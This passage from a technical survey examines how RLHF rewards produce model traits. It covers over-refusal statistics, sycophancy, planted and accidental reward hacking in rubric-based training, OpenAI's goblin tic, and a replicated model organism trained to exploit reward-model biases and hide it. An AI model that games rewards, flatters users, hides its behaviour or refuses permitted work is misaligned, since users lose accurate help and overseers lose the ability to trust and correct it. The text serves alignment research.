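| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ | $h + 2.5\,s$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 2.4 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 2.6 |

If the request is harmless and the 0.6 safety score is wrong, the product favors the full answer, while the sum ranks it below a bare refusal. But if the score is correct, the product favors a mild violation over a safe alternative. How well the product works therefore depends on how steeply the safety score falls for minor violations.

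OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using an old method and the other a new one. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers were also more helpful than the old version's, slightly on harmless prompts and by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. When they compared pairs of answers, they found the new version's more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

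The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to how it was measured, because a bare refusal gets the lowest rating and the new training specifically rewards alternatives. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplication, because the new version was also trained on different example answers in supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, but the two models differ in many other ways.

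Other developers have also moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of post-training research that replaces them with explanations and safer alternatives.

### Raters who want different things

A helpfulness or safety score fitted to human comparisons depends on who made the comparisons and what they wanted. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. In Arena's votes, refusing lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. When one answer refuses and the other doesn't, the refusal wins roughly 57% of the time for those HH-RLHF requests and 35% of the time in Arena. The strongest examples in Arena were refusals of toxic requests that lost to unsafe answers. Avoiding sexual content also lowered an answer's win rate in Arena, by 14 points.

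Many of the HH-RLHF comparisons came from workers looking for harmful responses, while Arena's visitors wanted their requests answered. A developer who mixes the datasets trains the reward model on conflicting judgments about refusals.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what a reward model learns in this situation. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as the instructions they followed. With hidden context, ordinary preference training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it would beat a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over all raters.

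Suppose users ask how lock-picking works. One group of raters chooses a full answer over a refusal 90% of the time, and another chooses the refusal 90% of the time. If each group makes half the comparisons, the full answer wins 50% overall, and the reward model scores the full answer and the refusal equally, even though no rater considers them equally good.

If the first group supplies 60% of the comparisons, the full answer wins 58% of them and its reward is 0.32 higher. At β = 10, a policy that started out refusing half the time would then refuse only 4% of the time. If the second group supplies 60%, the same policy would refuse 96% of the time. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and only each group's share of the comparisons differs. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so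 that a wide range reveals disagreement among raters.

Movva and colleagues tried a more direct repair by reversing the choices in the Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal won. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% after 1,000 reversals (random guessing scores 25%). Its accuracy on the other subjects stayed within the margin of error.

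This gain is 37 percentage points, although the paper's summary gives it as 37%. It was measured on a reward model, not a policy, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot's refusals would change. Reversing choices could also cause over-refusal if some of the 1,000 refusals were of harmless requests.

### Refusals in current models

Safer models have tended to refuse more harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench, an earlier test with 80,000 prompts, found this pattern across 32 models. Its own test, from May 2026, gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts. Each task came in three versions that asked for the same kind of work on different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a tightly controlled protein such as a bacterial toxin.

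Across all three versions, refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Some refusals may be right, such as declining to work on a toxin, so these rates don't measure over-refusal. A more informative measure subtracts the share of benign tasks a model refuses from the share of the most dangerous tasks it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the highest difference, 0.79, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's difference was 65% lower than those of earlier versions, with no improvement on the dangerous tasks, which suggests that it refused more of the benign ones.

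Low refusal rates can also mislead. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only 1 of 75 attempts at clearly harmful prompts, so they probably answered the benign tasks because they rarely refuse anything.

Some refusals may come from the service that provides access to a model and not from the model itself. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, and on the plainly harmful prompts every refusal was reported as blocked by a content filter. Rewording the system prompt changed the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 6.7 points, but it changed those of three models from other companies by 27 to 87 points. The researchers conclude that the cause probably lies in the service they used to reach Anthropic's models and not in the models' weights. Before tracing a refusal back to a reward, one should therefore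 check that the model itself produced it.

Counting refusals also misses evasive answers, because a benchmark that sorts answers only into refused and not refused would count them as full compliance. Half of the 18 leading models in the test tended to help with the most dangerous tasks while hedging or leaving out important parts.

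## When a reward adds up several scores, which one produced the behavior?

If a policy refuses too much and its reward has two scores, such as helpfulness and safety, the developer can examine both. Many current rewards have far more scores. If a policy trained on one of these rewards starts putting everything in lists, the developer has to work out which score to change. They can calculate each score's contribution from logged data, or train again without one of the scores.

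### Splitting the change by score

Under weak optimization pressure, each score contributes β times its weight times its covariance with a trait to the change in that trait, just as each attribute did in reward models built from named attributes. Suppose the reward is a judge model's score with a weight of 1.0 plus a format score with a weight of 0.5, and half of the reference model's answers contain lists. Lists have a covariance of 0.02 with the judge's score and 0.10 with the format score. At β = 1, the judge's score contributes 1.0 × 0.02 = 0.02 and the format score contributes 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Training therefore makes lists about 7 percentage points more common, and 5 of those points come from the format score despite its smaller weight. This calculation needs only a batch of the reference model's answers with each score recorded separately, not a training run.

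Under strong optimization pressure, the separate effects of the scores no longer add up to their combined effect. After weighting, answers with lists lead plain answers by 0.08 on the judge's score and by 0.20 on the format score. If all answers with lists have the same scores, and all plain answers do too, then at β = 10 the judge's score alone would raise the share of answers with lists from 50% to 69%, and the format score alone would raise it to 88%. These rises of 19 and 38 points sum to 57, but both scores together would raise the share to 94%, a rise of 44 points.

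Splitting the change step by step through training gives parts that do add up to the total. Each small increase in β changes the trait in proportion to its covariance with the reward under the current policy, and this covariance is the sum of one part for each score. Summed from β = 0 to β = 10, the judge's score accounts for 12.7 of the 44.3 points and the format score for 31.6. A developer can approximate this in a real run by logging every score and computing the split on each batch. The split describes the run that took place and doesn't predict the effect of removing a score. Training without the format score would lower lists from 94% to 69%, a drop of 25 points rather than 31.6.

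Some rewards combine scores without simply adding them. OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 multiplies helpfulness by safety, so the value of a safer answer depends on how helpful it is. A gate, such as a rule that rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, also makes one score's effect depend on another. So does a cap, because if the total can't exceed 1, a format bonus adds nothing to an answer that already gets 1 from the judge. Under weak optimization pressure, a trait's covariance with the whole reward still predicts how the trait will change, but there is no longer a unique way to divide that covariance among the scores.

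### Normalization changes what the weights mean

GRPO, the method used in much current reinforcement learning, rescales rewards before using them. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the answer's advantage, sets how strongly the update makes that answer more or less likely.

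*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that normalizing the summed reward within a group of answers discards information. Suppose a group has two answers, each given two scores of 0 or 1. If one answer earns 0 points in total, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other earns 1 point or 2. GDPO instead normalizes each score within the group, adds the normalized scores, and then rescales the whole batch. Before the rescaling, the advantages are ±0.71 when the other answer earns 1 point and ±1.41 when it earns 2.

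Normalizing the sum also makes each score's influence depend on the others. Suppose a format score has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a group after weighting. If it were the only score, normalization would raise that to 1. Now add a judge's score that is unrelated to formatting and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum has a standard deviation of about 0.51, so after normalization the format score's standard deviation is only about 0.2. The push toward the format is about 80% weaker, even though the score's weight is the same. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning sheet music into programs, also notes that scores with high variance can dominate regardless of the intended weights.

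The same scores with the same weights can produce different behavior depending on how they are normalized. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, using one score for correct calls and one for the output format, and averaged five runs of each method. The trained model used the correct format 76.3% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 80.7% when each score was normalized separately. When the researchers subtracted the group average but did not divide by the standard deviation, the model never used the correct format.

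Normalizing each score separately probably also has a drawback. It gives scores that barely vary across answers the same spread as scores that vary a lot, so noise in a judge's grades could count as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

### Retraining with a score removed

The direct way to test a score is term ablation, which means training again with that score removed or reweighted and comparing the results. It can mislead when two scores encourage the same trait. Suppose a developer trains four policies and counts the answers with lists:

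| Scores in the reward | Answers with lists |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 20% |
| Judge's score only | 75% |
| Format score only | 75% |
| Both | 80% |

Together, the two scores raised the use of lists by 60 points. Removing either one from the full reward lowers it by only 5 points, so each score seems nearly harmless when tested this way.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoid this by averaging over every order in which one could add the scores. A score adds 55 points if it comes first (20% to 75%) and 5 if it comes second (75% to 80%), so each score gets credit for 30 points and the credits add up to 60. For $n$ scores, the credit for score $k$ is

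$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(B \cup \{k\}) - v(B)\big]$$

where $B$ is the set of scores that come before $k$ in a given order and $v$ is the share of answers with the trait after training on a set of scores.

Shapley values can hide whether a developer needs to remove one score or both to fix a behavior. Suppose instead that lists stay at 20% with either score alone and reach 80% only with both. Removing either score now lowers lists by 60 points, so removing one is enough, whereas in the first case the developer would have to remove both. The Shapley values are again 30 each, but the four measurements in the table show the difference. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) reports a real case in which scores depend on each other. A model learned to ask clarifying questions about images from scores for ambiguity, novelty and relevance, and removing any one of them made the questions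 much less effective.

Testing every combination of $n$ scores takes $2^n$ training runs, which is 32 for five scores and 1,024 for ten. Removing one score at a time takes only $n + 1$. Best-of-N can preview the results without any training, because the developer scores each answer once and can then pick the winner under every combination.

Training runs also differ by chance. If the share of answers with lists varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of almost 6 points, which is enough to hide a 5-point effect. Reducing it to 2 points takes eight runs of each version. Few published ablations use that many.

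### Ablations of real rewards

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, designed a reward with five scores to reduce sycophancy and then removed each in turn. Each of their prompts included evidence for one side of a question, and in most a supposed authority also asserted an opinion. A small model judged whether one text supported or contradicted another, and the researchers built most of the scores from its judgments. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

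| Score removed | Drift under pressure (lower is better) | Faithfulness to evidence (higher is better) | Response to opposite evidence (higher is better) | Hedging and agreement (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| Pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| Context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| Position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
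| Agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |

Removing each score mainly damaged one measure, and Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the scores control independent behaviors. This pattern is partly a result of how the measures were built, because they use the same small model as the scores and similar formulas. The factual correctness score has the same formula as context fidelity, so removing it in effect lowers the weight on context fidelity for factual questions, and removing either score hurt the same measure. The table gives one number per condition and no estimate of how much runs vary. Skipping the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning damaged all four measures, an effect that changing only the reward would not have revealed.

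Removing a score can also reveal a trait it was suppressing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The developers added a score equal to the share of words in the intended language, which slightly worsened performance. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a multilingual model with a similar score and then removed it. Accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. OpenAI suspected that something similar happened to GPT-4o when the company added the thumbs-up signal and weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

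Lowering a score's weight is a weaker test of its influence than removing the score. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with one score for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 85.6% of answers exceeded the limit before training and only 2.1% did after GRPO with equal weights. Halving the weight on length changed that share by just 0.2 percentage points, and long answers clearly returned only at a weight of 0.25. Brevity is so much easier to learn than correctness that the policy learns it at almost any weight, so the small change from halving the weight doesn't show that the length score had little effect.

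Changing the formula worked better. When Liu and colleagues gave the length score only for correct answers, 29.2% of answers exceeded the limit, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and changing the weight had a steadier effect on length. When they also normalized the scores separately, accuracy reached 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training.

Timing can also be a clue, because a trait that first appears after a score is added to training might come from that score. DeepSeek trained R1 with preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement-learning stage, having found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. But it added general instruction prompts at the same time, so timing alone can't show whether a trait that first appeared in those steps came from the rewards or the prompts.

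### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's odd habit of mentioning goblins through a reward with many signals. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to check those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming then, but both creatures were mentioned even more often with GPT-5.4.

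OpenAI first looked at where the words appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of them, Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The habit therefore wasn't spread evenly across the model, but this didn't yet show that the reward had caused it, since the instructions alone would encourage whimsical metaphors.

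OpenAI then did the first step of a trace separately for each score. With help from its coding agent Codex, it compared the rewards of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards of outputs for the same task that didn't. The score designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favoring the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere, because OpenAI had applied that score only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, as one would expect if training had made the words more probable whatever the prompt. Splitting the covariance on the prompts that received the Nerdy score would have missed this effect, because the other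 prompts had no such score to log.

Later training reused the outputs. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, along with other overused creatures such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. By then the immediate source was the fine-tuning examples, so someone who examined only GPT-5.5's rewards might not have found the origin.

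OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the score and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex against mentioning goblins. GPT-5.4 used creature words less after the personality was retired, but this shows only that the Nerdy instructions had been prompting it to use them. OpenAI did not report an ablation of the score, which would have trained the same model with and without it. It also did not publish the size of the score's preference, its weight in the total or the figures for the other signals, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the rise the score caused.

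OpenAI did not explain why the score favored creature words. The score may have rewarded the words themselves, or it may have rewarded playful writing in general, with goblins being common in the playful outputs. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same outputs and scoring them again would help distinguish these explanations. The score also may not have started the habit. OpenAI says the pattern may predate GPT-5.1, and a reward can only amplify words that a model already uses occasionally.

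### When the responsible score is known in advance

An investigation like OpenAI's can't be checked against the true answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made such a check possible by adding a known cause to the reward. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and health questions, choosing one trait to reward in each run. A judge model graded each answer, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had the chosen trait. The traits were certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a particular format.

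The same bonus had very different effects. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit it, and the researchers identified the step at which this began:

| Task | Trait with a bonus | Association with good answers | Step at which exploitation began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
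| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The third column gives the odds of the trait among good answers divided by its odds among the rest, measured in the first 60 steps. Within each task, traits more strongly associated with good answers spread sooner. This fits the covariance split, since a trait gains from every score it is positively correlated with. Exploitation never began in the other two runs (blessings in instruction following and the format in health questions). The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced these traits, so it had little chance to learn from the bonus.

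Varying the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 left the order of the traits unchanged. At every bonus size, the rigid format rose from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers in about 140 steps, apparently because the small model had difficulty producing it. So neither a score's weight nor how fast a trait rises reliably shows which score produced the trait.

The policies also got worse at the task. On a health benchmark, the policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4 and the one rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1. Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could find when the exploitation began from logs that contained only the total score. The best version was off by 20 steps on average. Each run had only one planted trait, though, so it is unknown how well such an agent would separate several at once.

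### Rubric items and the judge that grades them

Rubrics should make tracing easier, because each item describes something specific. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine and science. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A judge model marked each item as met ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward was the weighted share:

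$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than adding up the item scores, but the grade doesn't show how much each item counted.

Even the itemized version is hard to trace. Every prompt has its own items, so a developer has to sort them into types before asking which type encourages a trait. Gunjal and colleagues retrained policies after removing types of items or the importance labels, then tested them on 1,000 health conversations. The score was 37.2% with all items, 34.9% with only the essential items, 37.2% without the pitfalls, and 38.8% without the importance labels. These scores measure overall quality, so removing the pitfalls could have made answers longer or more confident without changing the total.

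A policy can also earn an item's points without satisfying the item if the judge grades it wrongly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separated these errors from faults in the rubric without any retraining. Three stronger models graded the same answers against the same items as the training judge. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the policy's newly earned items that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, which Gunjal and colleagues also used, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

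The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted an answer that met only part of an item, gave credit for something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions were similar for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many mistakes.

To find faults in the rubric itself, the researchers had the panel compare answers with and without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. A better judge would not correct this, because the rubrics put little weight on avoiding these problems. The researchers trained each setup only once, so they can't say how much these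 figures would vary between runs.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random subset of the rubric items at each training step, so that a policy can't depend on any one of them. Removing 30% to 50% of the items worked best. Scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on one outside benchmark and 7% on another, and the training judge gave less undeserved credit. The method weakens the incentive to exploit individual items, but it doesn't identify which ones the policy was exploiting.

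The judge's instructions can also introduce a trait. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, because they might lead a judge to prefer sycophantic answers. A language model wrote grading criteria for each value without being told about sycophancy, but some of the criteria rewarded it anyway. Those for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

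For each value, the researchers trained two policies from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one with a judge that emphasized the value and one with a judge that favored its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the policy whose judge emphasized the value showed more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. Training with a neutrally instructed judge gave a rate of 37.9%. The average gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended. For supportiveness, the gap reached 6 points.

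Only the judge's instructions differed within a pair, which is good evidence that the wording caused the difference. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen the values most likely to produce that difference. For 20 values picked at random, emphasizing the value raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

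## What would it take to establish the whole chain for one trait?

Most of the studies described so far test one step of a trace. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found a slight preference for agreement in human comparisons but did not alter those comparisons to see whether the policy would change. Shapira and colleagues wrote that an explanation of sycophancy that runs from comparison data through a biased reward to the policy "remains incomplete".

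The full claim is that if the raters had chosen differently, the reward model would have scored answers differently, and that this change in scores would have made the policy behave differently. Statisticians call this causal mediation, with the reward model as the mediator.

### Mediated and direct effects

Suppose a developer has the original comparisons and an altered copy in which agreeing answers no longer have an advantage, and trains a reward model on each. The pipeline also uses the comparisons a second time, taking the chosen answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The developer trains a policy for every combination and measures how often it agrees with false beliefs (the figures are invented):

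| Data for fine-tuning | Reward model from original data | Reward model from altered data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62% | 47% |
| Altered | 57% | 42% |

Altering the data everywhere lowers agreement by 20 points, from 62% to 42%. The mediated effect is the part that comes from replacing only the reward model, which is 15 points. The direct effect is the part that comes from altering the data while the reward model stays the same, which is 5 points. If $Y(d, r)$ is the rate of agreement with fine-tuning data $d$ and reward model $r$, and a prime marks the altered version, then

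$$Y(d,r) - Y(d',r') = \underbrace{Y(d,r) - Y(d,r')}_{\text{mediated}} + \underbrace{Y(d,r') - Y(d',r')}_{\text{direct}}$$

Here the reward model accounts for 15 points in both rows. In a real run the two figures may differ, because fine-tuning changes how often the policy samples agreeing answers and therefore how much the reward can amplify them. If they do, the developer should report both. If the pipeline uses the comparisons only to train the reward model, the direct effect is zero by design.

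### Routes around the reward model

The raters' preference for agreement does not explain the remaining 42% in the example. Some of it may come from pretraining, like the deference to claims in a prompt that Yao and colleagues found. In 196 of their 200 comparisons between two suggestions, the one that moved a model's answers more before post-training also did so afterward.

Supervised fine-tuning can also introduce a trait. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied, this stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. Other companies' chatbots wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so a trait learned from them may still trace back to human comparisons, but through a reward model that outsiders can't examine.

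DPO has no separate reward model to replace, so experiments with it can show that the comparisons changed the trait but can't divide the effect into mediated and direct parts.

A reward can also change a model's behavior on prompts where it was never applied, as when the mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The trait therefore needs to be measured on every kind of prompt, including those the reward didn't cover.

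### A complete experiment

To test whether raters' choices make a policy agree with false beliefs, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Hold the base model, the prompts, the pairs of answers and all training settings fixed, so that only the labels differ.
2. Change the labels on mixed pairs only. If agreeing answers won 5,500 of 10,000 mixed pairs, reversing 500 of those wins produces an even split. The reversals should leave warmer and longer answers winning as often as before, or the new labels will also teach the reward model to value warmth and length less. A control version reverses 500 labels at random on pairs that are not mixed.
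3. Train three reward models on each version of the labels, with different random seeds.
4. Measure the reward gap on false-belief prompts, both on the reference model's ordinary answers and on counterfactual pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry assumptions it should fall from 0.20 to about zero.
5. Train three policies against each reward model. At β = 5 and a starting rate of 40%, the theory predicts 65% agreement with the original labels and 40% with the altered ones.
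6. Measure agreement on new prompts, including some where the user is right, with graders who played no part in the reward.
7. Keep the original data and replace only the reward model, first with one trained on the altered labels and then with the original one edited to remove its reward gap. The edited version tests whether the gap itself matters, since two separately trained reward models may differ in other ways.

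With three versions of the labels, three reward models per version and three policies per reward model, there are 27 training runs, and the replacements in the last step add 18. If runs with identical setups differ by about 4 points, these runs are plenty to detect a 25-point effect. Detecting a direct effect of 5 points would need more runs.

Several results would refute the trace. If the reward gap stays at 0.20 after the labels change, the reward model's preference came from somewhere else, perhaps its base model. If the gap disappears but the policies still agree 65% of the time, the gap didn't produce the trait. And if random reversals lower agreement just as much, the drop comes from a noisier reward model. A null result means little unless the setup could have detected an effect, so the developer should also plant a strong preference, say an 80% win rate for agreeing answers, and confirm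 that agreement rises.

Establishing the whole chain would show that the raters' choices caused the trait, but not that the raters were wrong. *BA-DPO* proves this limit for a model in which each rater $k$ adds a personal bonus $\theta_k$ to every answer with a given attribute. Raising the true reward for the attribute and lowering every rater's bonus by the same amount leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. The votes can therefore show that one rater is more biased than another, but not whether a preference shared by all raters is a bias or reflects a real difference in quality, so someone has to decide how common the attribute should be.

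### Studies that changed the comparisons

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) came closest to this experiment for sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they altered comparisons and retrained policies with DPO. The table compares their work with the main studies described earlier. "Both steps" means the researchers changed the comparisons and followed the effect through a reward model to a policy.

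| Study | Trait | What the researchers observed | What they tested by intervention | New policy trained? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma and colleagues | Sycophancy | Comparisons, reward model and policy | Nothing | Yes, but with no altered version |
| Shapira and colleagues | Agreement with false beliefs | Reward gap and best-of-N answers | Nothing | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Sycophancy | Change at each training stage | Nothing | No |
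| OpenAI on goblins | Creature words | Reward and policy | Nothing | No ablation |
| Movva and colleagues | Refusals | Raters' choices | Comparisons to reward | No |
| He and colleagues | Padding and similar habits | Reward model's preferences | Comparisons to reward | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Length and sycophancy | Reward model's preferences | Reward to policy | Yes |
| Singhal and colleagues | Length | Comparisons, reward model and policy | Both steps | Yes |
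| Zhang and colleagues, *From Lists to Emojis* | Bold text and lists | Formatting of winning answers | Both steps | Yes |
| Mu and colleagues | Over-refusal | Missing low-rated refusals | Both steps | Yes |
| Hahm and colleagues | Planted features | Comparisons, reward model and policy | Both steps | Yes |
| *BA-DPO* | Names in signatures, length | Raters' bias | Comparisons to policy | Yes |
| Blank and colleagues | Abandoning correct answers | Change at each training stage | Comparisons to policy | Yes |

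Length is the most completely traced of the traits that were not deliberately planted, because the comparisons that Singhal and colleagues balanced for length could affect the policy only through the reward model. But balancing also made the reward model less accurate, and they did not control for that. The formatting study planted its bias, so it shows that a bias can pass from preference data to the policy, but not how much this contributed to formatting in any released model.

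The same is true of the planted preferences in *BA-DPO*. The researchers ended each answer with a signature and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favored signatures with certain names about seven times in ten when the answers were otherwise equal. DPO raised the share of signatures with favored names from 50% to 96%. Adding a term for the raters' bias to the loss removed 81% to 95% of this shift.

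Hahm and colleagues followed planted features through the comparisons and the reward model to the policy. A feature also spread, more weakly, in policies that had no planted association between the feature and quality. When they tested replacement reward models, these slightly disfavored the feature on counterfactual pairs, yet best-of-N still selected answers with the feature more often because those answers were better in other respects. In the last step of the experiment, a trait that persists after a developer replaces the reward model may therefore still come from the reward.

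Some studies retrain policies on changed labels but don't measure a trait. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a reward model disagreed with, then trained one DPO policy on the original labels and one on the changed labels. The win rate against the starting model was 51.0% for the first policy and 55.7% for the second. Comparing the two policies' length, refusals and agreement would have taken little extra work.

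### A trait that mixed pairs would miss

Blank and colleagues studied OLMo 3, whose DPO data includes 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. These labels rest on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers, and nobody compared the answers in each pair.

The test used questions that every model in the study answered correctly, followed by objections such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate to 35%. Training on the same pairs with every label reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

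The labels reward whatever distinguishes one writer from the other. If model $C$ writes all the chosen answers and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies with different pairs of writers and found that the logarithm of this ratio for each pair explained 76% of the variation in how often the policies gave in.

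Only 11 examples in the whole DPO dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer won only 10.6% of the time, a log-odds of −2.1. Someone relying on that statistic would have predicted less sycophancy. But training on the data made the model back down more often after an objection, which is a different behavior from endorsing a false premise.

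An experiment that reversed labels only on mixed pairs would have left nearly all of these comparisons unchanged and probably found no effect. The experiment therefore also needs a version of the data in which the chosen and rejected answers come from the same model, or in which every label is reversed. Removing suspicious examples is no substitute. Filtering out 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's probe method, which had worked for harmful compliance, did not reduce the behavior.

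These results concern how developers build comparisons and don't show what human raters prefer. They also depend on the test. When Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 with objections that often contained arguments and citations, they found that DPO raised its rate of abandoning correct answers by only 3.3 points. Both teams found that the rate fell slightly in Tülu 3, whose DPO answers came from a mixture of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, Tülu 3's rate more than doubled.

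### When the reward never scored the trait

Tracing a trait back through rewards can also identify the wrong cause. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal that behavior, as a test for auditors. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

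They first trained the model on invented documents about some 50 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even if it doesn't suit the dish. They then used DPO to favor answers that exploited more of these biases, but left out five biases and every example to which any of the five could have applied. DPO still made the model exploit those five more often than it had after training on the documents alone.

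Suppose that chocolate was one of the five. The documents introduced the idea that reward models favor chocolate in recipes, but the model's habit of adding it grew while the reward was favoring other biases from the same documents. Apparently the model had learned to do whatever the documents said reward models favor, so penalizing chocolate would correct only one result of what it had learned. An auditor who followed only the rewards would find that no score had ever favored chocolate and that no training pair contained a recipe, and would wrongly conclude that the habit came entirely from earlier training.

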